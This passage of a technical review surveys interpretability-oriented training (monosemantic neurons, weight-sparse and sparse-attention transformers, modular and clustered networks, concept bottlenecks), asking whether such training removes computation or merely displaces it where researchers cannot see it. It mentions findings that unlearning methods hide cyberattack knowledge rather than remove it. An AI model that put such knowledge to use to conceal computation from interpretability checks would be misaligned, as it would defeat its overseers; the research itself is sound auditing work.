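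His explanation is that a neuron starts with one job and extends it to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. He also argues that a network with too few neurons gives them broader concepts, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together.

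Cammarata's results on image models are the most relevant to interpretability penalties. He and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. With architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, at the same model size and with the same training data. These changes were not aimed at interpretability, so there was no interpretability score to exploit during training. The improvement is therefore easier to trust than an equally large one from a penalty, although a rater can still misjudge a neuron.

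His 90% figure depends partly on how far one looks into the weak activations, and SoLU's problem also lay there. Cammarata says that including them mostly adds *related* meanings. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The weak activations of the "left/right" neuron were unrelated to its main meaning, but they appeared after normalisation in a model designed to suppress shared features, so the two observations can both be correct. He also warns against optimising directly for a single cleanliness score.

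Other work supports parts of his case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. This result concerns how few parts an explanation needs, and those parts could still be hard to understand individually.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although its activations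 alone make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron. A penalty based only on what activates a neuron would push training to break up a neuron whose effect is already simple.

*DUNE* (2026) gives three counterexamples, all neurons in a very small model, Gemma 3 270M. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third scored 0.93 on an automated test of interpretability, the highest of the three. Three examples don't show how common such neurons are, but they suggest that a neuron can score well while responding to quite different kinds of input. They also cover only what activates the neurons, so Shone and Dunlap might find that some of them have simpler effects.

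testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to models with non-public architectures, although the author expects at least some of them to carry over.

### How much do weak activations matter?

If weak activations barely affect what a model does, it matters less that researchers overlook them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

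They also found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, though they call some genuinely polysemantic. An AI system wrote a short description of each neuron it studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The model containing the neurons depended more on stronger activations, and the descriptions fitted those activations more precisely.

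This is much better evidence than the SoLU ratings, because it measures what the weak activations do. An ordinary model of this kind is unlikely to rely on them for a large part of its everyday computation. The evidence is weaker for rare behaviour. Suppose 0.13% of a model's text was Arabic, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and an ablation doubled the loss on those tokens. If Arabic was about as hard to predict as other text, the overall loss would rise by 0.13%, so a 2.9% rise could include more than twenty failures of that size. A safety researcher looking for a rare behaviour would need to measure the loss on that behaviour separately.

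The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, a person would have a great many to read for each token.

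The original test also left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model needed to keep about 12% of its active neurons, whereas Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the active neurons in the chosen experts. Neurons may look single-purpose partly because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, sends them only one kind of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's sorting. It has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends less on which token it receives. It has also not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, though it plans to.

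If ordinary neurons are even roughly as clean as these studies suggest, a developer has less to gain from a penalty on polysemantic neurons. Leaving neurons out of the training objective also lets researchers use them to check for hiding caused by other kinds of training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with public models trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original and concluded that most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. However, single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

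## Do sparse weights and sparse attention leave less room for hidden computation?

SoLU changed how neurons respond but left their connections in place. A stricter approach removes most of the connections, which leaves fewer paths for computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

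Most of these models had a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to all the channels. These models had so few nonzero weights that each neuron could use only a few channels, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many.

### Training with few connections

After each ordinary weight update, the training procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. The procedure also limits activations, but less strictly, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

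This constraint blocks several ways a model could satisfy a penalty without becoming easier to interpret. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because the constraint limits the number of nonzero weights rather than their size. A rotation would usually turn a few large weights into many small ones, most of which the constraint would set to zero. Moving a computation from an MLP to an attention block doesn't avoid the constraint either, because every matrix must have the same fraction of zeros.

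Gao and colleagues deliberately left one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. They did this so that the sparse weights would not have to memorise which pairs of tokens are common. Those simple statistics go into the table instead, where they are easy to read.

A model with sparse weights may still do the same computation twice. Each copy uses up connections, but training doesn't reward the model for using fewer than its limit.

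### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together, along with the connections between them. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

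For each task, the researchers attached a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation. They then used gradient descent to adjust the switches, reducing both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target was a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the correct token. They measured a circuit's size by its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

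The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, since it could do the task with all nodes outside it fixed at their averages. The circuits were also necessary, since performance collapsed when the researchers ablated a circuit and left the rest of the network running. A complete backup elsewhere in the network would have prevented that collapse.

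### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. It uses an attention head, one of several units in an attention block that copy information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from each earlier token. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's *value* the head copies.

In the first layer's MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token of the string therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

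The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues think someone could probably have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. On ordinary code, only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning.

The description treats the head's query as a constant because it looked like one. Fixing the query at one value on all kinds of code hurt performance about 18% as much as deleting it. Most of its contribution is therefore as simple as it looks, but on some code the query apparently does something that the description omits.

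### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model first marks every opening bracket. A head in layer 2 averages these marks over the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

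The model counts brackets by taking an average, which is unreliable, so Gao and colleagues could predict when it would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. With two opening brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. If the inner list grows until there are 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model closes only one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average, which can make the model close two lists when there is only one.

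Both predictions were correct. The long-list failure occurred in the whole model, with nothing ablated, and even in dense models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation could have failed on inputs that weren't used to find it.

The researchers may not have understood everything these components do. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task. This seriously limits the search for hidden computation, because researchers have no examples of a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

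### What stayed unclear

The team interpreted three circuits by hand, including these two, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model. Much wider models might remove it.

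The bracket counter raises a different problem because the *size* of its depth signal matters. Explaining such a node requires saying what each level of activation means, as well as when the node is active. The researchers tested how common this is by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many tasks, but the results were noisy. For a given total number of parameters, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but generally made it harder to reduce their nodes to two values. One possible reason is that a model with fewer connections sends more information through each of them. If so, this is a mild form of displacement, and counting edges would overstate how much clearer the model has become.

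The short description of the bracket counter also depends on some merging by hand. The attention block in layer 3 writes to the depth channel in nearly the same pattern as the one in layer 2, so the researchers removed the layer 3 signal and enlarged the layer 2 signal to compensate. They warn that this kind of merging can hide superposition if two nodes that look redundant do different things on other inputs.

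They therefore checked it on ordinary code. Deleting the layer 3 signal raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing the signal with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by 0.0007. The copy thus accounts for more than four-fifths of what layer 3 contributes through this channel. A similar replacement for the last MLP recovered slightly less than four-fifths. The researchers consider the remainder small enough to ignore, which is probably true for explaining how the model counts brackets. But ruling out hidden computation would require explaining the remainder as well.

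### Do the circuits match the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, and two of them did on a third.

Drori then found that the search for circuits can produce a clean explanation of something the model doesn't do. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In every example used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same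 gender. The whole model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been doing something else.

The search could even find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to end a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the network was turned off. One node was active on male names in the whole model but on female names in the circuit.

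Normalisation partly explains this, as it did with SoLU. When most nodes are off, the activations shrink, and the last normalisation step scales up the rest. A few nodes can then produce a confident answer that they could not produce in the whole model. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

Drori points out that these results show flaws in the circuit search rather than in the training. A weight-sparse model may well be easier to understand than a dense one even if a particular circuit misdescribes it. The explanation of the bracket counter is also better supported than most, because Gao and colleagues tested it on the whole model. But small circuits alone are weak evidence that the model is doing no other computation.

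Circuits in sparse models may also be small simply because the whole network has fewer weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted most of the weights of a vision transformer, an image classifier, after training. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the circuits for recognising a class of image had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, because there were fewer weights everywhere. But they included a slightly larger share of the network's nodes, nearly 16% instead of 15%.

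The same kind of arithmetic probably doesn't explain all of the 16-fold difference, since Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. Zhang suggests that a model trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around it, whereas deleting weights after training leaves the old organisation in place. But Drori's comparison let normalisation amplify the surviving nodes, and Zhang found that this can make a sparse network's circuits look smaller than they are. Nobody has yet repeated the main comparison with a search that fixes this.

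*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result on necessity. In a weight-sparse model the team trained, about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, removing the circuit did almost no harm or slightly improved performance on two of four tasks. The model may have had another way to do those tasks, or the method may have selected the wrong components, since it ranked them by estimated importance instead of learning which to switch off. About a third of the model's weights were nonzero, so it is a poor test of what happens when only 1 in 1,000 are.

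### Explaining one weight at a time

A harder test is to understand the surviving weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single MLP weights to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to describe where each weight matters, for example after "called" and "shouted".

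To test a description on new text, they kept the weight only at the positions the program marked as important. This had to prevent at least three-quarters of the harm caused by removing the weight everywhere. Keeping the weight only at the other positions had to prevent at most a quarter of that harm, and the description could apply to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that reliably held on new text |
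|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps here, especially for weights with large effects, about a quarter of which passed. Still, the great majority of nonzero weights in the sparse models have no short description that works. Some have effects too small to measure, and others may need a longer description or make sense only in combination. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

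### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to use. Part of the reason is that AI chips get their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an H100, a common AI chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that some of it will always remain. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier.

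In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one member of the team calls this a "terrible cost", but considers it worthwhile because it makes the circuits so clean. On this view, the aim is to learn how transformers work by studying small, clear ones, and having to train a special model is a drawback. One way to apply the lessons is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their activations. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type, though a second example worked less well.

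Yan and colleagues avoid most of the training by splitting each weight matrix of an existing model into a product of two sparse matrices. After some fine-tuning, a version of GPT-2 split this way predicted text about as well as their weight-sparse model, using less than 1% as much training text. Removing its circuits impaired its performance on all four tasks. However, the sparse version only approximates the original model and can miss some of what that model does.

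Limiting how many neurons are active is also much more efficient than limiting how many weights exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 strongest can be active on any token. The others output exactly zero, so normalisation has no faint signals to amplify, as it did in SoLU models. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether the neuron was active in a passage 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match that loss.

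A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of the model's predictions. But these circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the model's attention blocks were unconstrained. If some of the computation had moved into attention, the neuron counts would not show it.

### Making attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put the constraint on attention instead. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, they took finished models and trained them further to use fewer connections between tokens. Every attention head gets a gate for each pair of tokens. The better the query matches the key, the more likely the gate is to open, and a closed gate lets nothing through. Training then tries to

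minimise the expected number of open gates, while keeping the task loss at or below τ

Here τ (tau) is a limit on the loss, which the developer sets close to the original model's loss. Training adjusts the penalty strength automatically, increasing the pressure to close gates while the loss is below τ and easing it when the loss rises above τ.

Removing nearly all the attention connections from two models raised their loss only slightly. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, far fewer than one per token in each head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 before. Across all the tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

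The penalty applies only to the gates, but the extra training also changed the MLPs. An MLP cannot move information between tokens, but it could pack more information into what an attention head copies, and a later MLP could unpack it. An open gate adds the same penalty however much information passes through it, so sending more information through fewer gates would lower the total penalty.

Draye and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 still used the same heads. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same as before. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers see reorganising the computation into simpler pathways as the purpose of the method. Work probably moved between heads, but they compared the new model with the original, not with one that had the same extra training without the penalty. Zhang found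 that extra training alone can change neurons about as much as deleting weights does. Extra training could therefore explain some of the turnover in heads, though it is unlikely to explain a 97-fold drop in connections.

Draye and colleagues report no similar comparison for the MLPs, so we don't know whether the MLPs do more of the computation in the sparse model. One could test this by ablating each MLP in the original and sparse models and comparing how much performance drops. Training new probes on what the remaining heads copy could show whether each connection now carries more information.

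The team also traced individual features through GPT-2 with cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that approximate a model's MLPs using sparse features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads working in parallel carried most of the effect of the "large" features directly to the answer, "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings are known, that these tools can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. The direct route from "large" to "small" could be such an error. The count of 9 heads instead of 61 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from replacing the heads' activations in the model itself.

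## Do modules and labelled concepts contain the information assigned to them?

Sparse training limits the number of connections in a network, but the network can still be hard to study in pieces if every part depends on the others. Some researchers therefore train networks to form modules that people can study one at a time. Others make a network compute its answer from a short list of concepts that people have named. Both approaches draw a boundary inside the network, and explanations that rely on this boundary are wrong if much of the computation crosses it.

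### Charging for long connections

Neurons in an ordinary network have no location. If two neurons in a layer trade places and keep all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function, so training has no reason to keep related neurons together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in an imagined space and made long connections expensive, much as long nerve fibres cost a brain energy and room. They called the method brain-inspired modular training. Its loss is

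total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections)

plus a small penalty on the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The length of a connection is A times the sideways distance between its two neurons, plus a fixed gap between layers. At A = 0 all connections are equally long, and what remains is an ordinary absolute-value penalty, which favours sparsity but not locality.

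Gradient descent changes weights but cannot move neurons, so training can get stuck with long connections. Every 200 steps, the procedure takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its layer, choosing the swap that shortens the connections most. A swap lowers the penalty without changing the function the network computes. This would be a loophole in most interpretability penalties, but it is intended here because the rearranged network is easier to read.

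In one small problem, two outputs depended on separate pairs of inputs, and the network split into two parallel modules, each connected to the right pair. In another, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one layer ended up with just three active neurons, one for each square. The outputs shared these neurons, even though a locality penalty could in principle favour computing a square twice, close to each place that needs it, over sending it a long way.

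The method reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error grew roughly eightfold on one of the three formula tasks and roughly elevenfold on another, but stayed small on both.

A network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules probably hold different parts of the evidence. If each could do the sum alone, as Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting suggests, the remaining two would still get it right. Those two still carry quite a lot of the evidence, since guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

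Much of the evidence in *Seeing is Believing* consists of pictures of the trained networks, with each weight drawn as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks look sparse because the eye can't pick out the thinnest lines. Rescaling can also make a long connection thinner without reducing the information it carries. If a signal passes through a connection of length 4 and then one of length 1, both with weight 1, halving the first weight and doubling the second lowers the penalty from 5 to 4.

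Liu and colleagues checked the faint connections in one small problem by deleting weights in order from smallest to largest. Networks trained with the locality penalty had a better trade-off between the number of remaining weights and error than networks trained with the plain absolute-value penalty, so the faint connections probably did little in that problem. But short connections don't guarantee a simple code. In a small transformer that had to infer a multiplier from one example, no single active neuron determined the multiplier, and pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

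All of these experiments ran within two hours on a laptop-class processor. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty to reinforcement learning and adds methods for extracting the modules and working out what they do, so researchers no longer have to find them by eye.

### Penalising connections between clusters

A developer can also penalise the connections between modules directly, without using geometry. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are often easier to divide into clusters than random networks with the same distribution of weights, and that training can increase this clusterability with little loss of accuracy. However, the clusters can still be heavily connected to each other. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) used a clustering algorithm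 to split a layer of an image classifier in two, and only about 60% of the weight lay inside the clusters, compared with the 50% expected from a random split.

They therefore added what they called an enmeshment loss. They trained the classifier for one pass through the data, then sorted the neurons on both sides of one weight matrix into four clusters, according to how strongly the weights connected them. For ten more passes, training rewarded the network for keeping its weight inside the clusters. In the later version of the work, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure this as

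clusterability = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

and subtract λ × clusterability from the task loss. The formula printed in 2024 adds up the weights without squaring them. With that formula, two weights of 5 and −5 between clusters would cancel, and the layer would look perfectly separated. Squaring removes this loophole.

The later version also drops the clustering algorithm and instead divides the neurons, in order, into four equal blocks, usually before training starts. The algorithm had given a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training. Since neurons have no natural order, it makes sense that one division works about as well as another.

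The layer reached a clusterability of 0.99 while the classifier performed about as well as before. The researchers then used an automated search to delete every connection the network did not need to recognise a given class, such as trucks. The remaining circuits were on average 61.25% larger in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, so clustering had made them about 38% smaller. Circuits for handwritten digits were about a quarter smaller.

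A circuit can also shrink because the network has fewer weights left, as Zhang found in pruned image classifiers. Golechha and colleagues think this is unlikely here, because by their count only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, or less than 0.4%, run between clusters. But none of the circuits they plot for photographs uses more than about 1% of the weights, or some 2,700. If the search would otherwise have kept a few hundred of the penalised weights in each circuit, removing them could explain much of the difference. Comparing the circuits only outside the penalised layer would show whether it does.

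The count also shows how much of the network the penalty does not constrain. The layers before and after the clustered matrix can still mix the clusters, so a computation that used to combine two clusters inside the matrix can combine them one layer later instead. In language models, Golechha and colleagues penalised only the matrices leading into and out of the MLPs, so attention and the residual stream could still carry information between clusters. They note that matching the clusters of one layer to those of the next could produce deeper modules. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, they clustered every component completely, and the model still solved the task.

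They also argue on theoretical grounds that a clustered layer can hold exponentially fewer features, so researchers would have far fewer to search for. This follows only if each feature stays inside one cluster. When the next layer can read from all four clusters, a feature can be a direction that spans them, and the limit doesn't apply.

### Do the clusters divide the work or repeat it?

The clusterability score would be equally high whether four unconnected clusters did different jobs or the same job. Golechha and colleagues ran two ablations that help distinguish these cases. In one, they switched off all the clusters except one to see whether that cluster was sufficient to recognise a class of image. In the other, they switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. If the clusters were complete copies, each would be sufficient and none would be necessary.

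In the clustered image classifier, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, so the others cannot have contained a complete copy of that computation. The 2024 paper presented results of this kind as evidence that clustering makes a network specialise. The 2025 version reports the same tests on ordinary networks, where the "clusters" were arbitrary groups of neurons, and these also specialised in certain classes. It concludes that clustering did not make the modules more specialised. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025. In a version of Gemma, an open Google language model, trained further on chemistry questions, neither the clusters nor the arbitrary groups specialised much, and the clustered model performed worse.

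Clustering may reduce repetition in GPT-2. In an ordinary version trained further on Wikipedia, three or four groups of neurons could each produce the right prediction on their own for a large share of the text. In the clustered version, usually only one or two could, and for about 80% of the text no single cluster was enough. These ablations leave the rest of the model running. If attention and the other layers can already predict a word, every cluster will seem sufficient on its own, even if it computed nothing. Later components may also partly make up for a missing cluster.

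Nobody has measured directly whether two clusters compute the same thing. So, except in clear cases such as the trucks, we don't know how much of the clusters' separation comes from computing different things and how much from duplicating the same computation. A better test would train new probes for the same feature on each cluster, then ablate the clusters that contain it, first one at a time and then together.

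It isn't very surprising that the clusters failed to specialise, because nothing in the penalty pushes particular content into particular clusters, such as trucks into one and ships into another.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model does assign content, using concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "whiskers" or "tail". One part of the network scores the input for each concept, and another part computes the answer, such as "cat", from these scores alone. A user can read the scores as an explanation, and can also change the model's input to the second part by correcting a wrong score and rerunning it.

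The explanation is misleading if a score contains more than its concept. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage about the task occurs when

I(concept score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

A score can also leak information about other concepts, in which case it reveals more about them than the true concept does.

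Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave an early demonstration that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained a network on handwritten digits to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell from the two scores alone whether a digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, although half the digits were odd and two concepts that never vary should have given only 50% accuracy.

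The information was in the exact values of the scores. A network might give one digit a 0.03 chance of being a 4 and another a 0.0001 chance. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the higher one indicates a shape closer to a 4. The two scores in the experiment correlated with the main dimension along which the pictures differed, at −0.72 and −0.67. That dimension alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

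The concept network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it was never rewarded for carrying this information. The leakage was a by-product of using continuous scores. When both parts are trained together, the task loss can also reward leakage, especially if the list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent concepts: whether x, y and z were positive. The answer was yes if at least two were positive. They gave the bottleneck model concept labels only for x and y. Those labels determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, the answer depends on z. A network that received the true labels for x and y reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.) The bottleneck model reached 0.999.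 It had no node for z, but each of its two scores could predict whether z was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75.

The bottleneck itself caused this displacement. The task required z, but the designers left no place for it, so the model encoded it in concepts with other names. Someone who read the model's explanation would also have concluded that x mattered more to the answer than it did.

### Attempts to stop the leak

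The spare, unlabelled node that Mahinpei and colleagues added did not consistently align with the missing concept, z, and sometimes contained information about x and y as well. Even when all three concepts were labelled, every node still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6.

They also tried a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but in a test with digits, one could still predict any of the concepts from the representation of any other. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with its square is zero, although the number determines the square.

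Replacing scores with yes-or-no answers goes further, since "0.03" and "0.0001" both become "no". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. The model was highly accurate with continuous scores, which could only be due to leakage, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, when the concepts were yes-or-no. But yes-or-no answers also discard the model's uncertainty about the concept. The method therefore runs the concept network several times with random neurons switched off and rounds the scores each time. This recovered some accuracy on data designed to be ambiguous, while accuracy stayed near 50% where the concepts were irrelevant.

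Rounding is not a complete fix, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Each answer shows which side of some line a picture falls on, and enough answers together locate the picture fairly well. A long list of concepts may therefore leak information through the pattern of its answers, even when each answer is only yes or no.

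A developer can also train the answering part on the true concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that it never learns to use the extra information. This limits leakage but can greatly reduce accuracy. On a bird identification task with only 22 labelled concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's model of this kind was right 47.6% of the time.

### Is some leakage worth having?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. He would rather let the missing information through in a controlled way. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and keeps the information about each concept in a known place, where a user can change it.

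To encourage this, he adds a loss term that measures how well the model answers when the true values replace all its concept scores. He applied it to a bird classifier with 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 concepts. The classifier was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the non-leaky model, and it scored the concepts almost as well. It also responded well to corrections.

He then compared which inputs had the largest weights in the final linear step. With the new loss term, the leaky model shared an average of 4.31 of its top five inputs for each species with the non-leaky model. Without the term, it shared 2.01. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.45. So the term makes the leaky model use its concepts in much the same way as a non-leaky model.

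But this is weak evidence about the unlabelled activations. For example, five concept weights of 1 add up to 5, while 500 other weights of 0.02 add up to 10, and none of the 500 would appear in the top five. We also know the unlabelled activations matter in this model, because after several corrections it was more accurate than the non-leaky model given all 22 true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model cannot offer a fuller account when the concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. I expect most users identifying birds would agree, given a gain of 26 percentage points. His reply is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what else influenced an answer. He accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading patterns in its data, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks.

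### Side channels added on purpose

The 500 unlabelled activations are an example of a side channel, a path that deliberately carries extra information around the concepts. The designer at least knows where a side channel is, and can therefore cut it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use this to measure how far a model depends on it. They run the model once as usual and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is

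SIS = share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer

If 700 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 0.7. Its meaning depends on the task. For a balanced yes-or-no question, two unrelated sets of answers agree about half the time, so a score of 0.5 could mean that the concepts contribute nothing.

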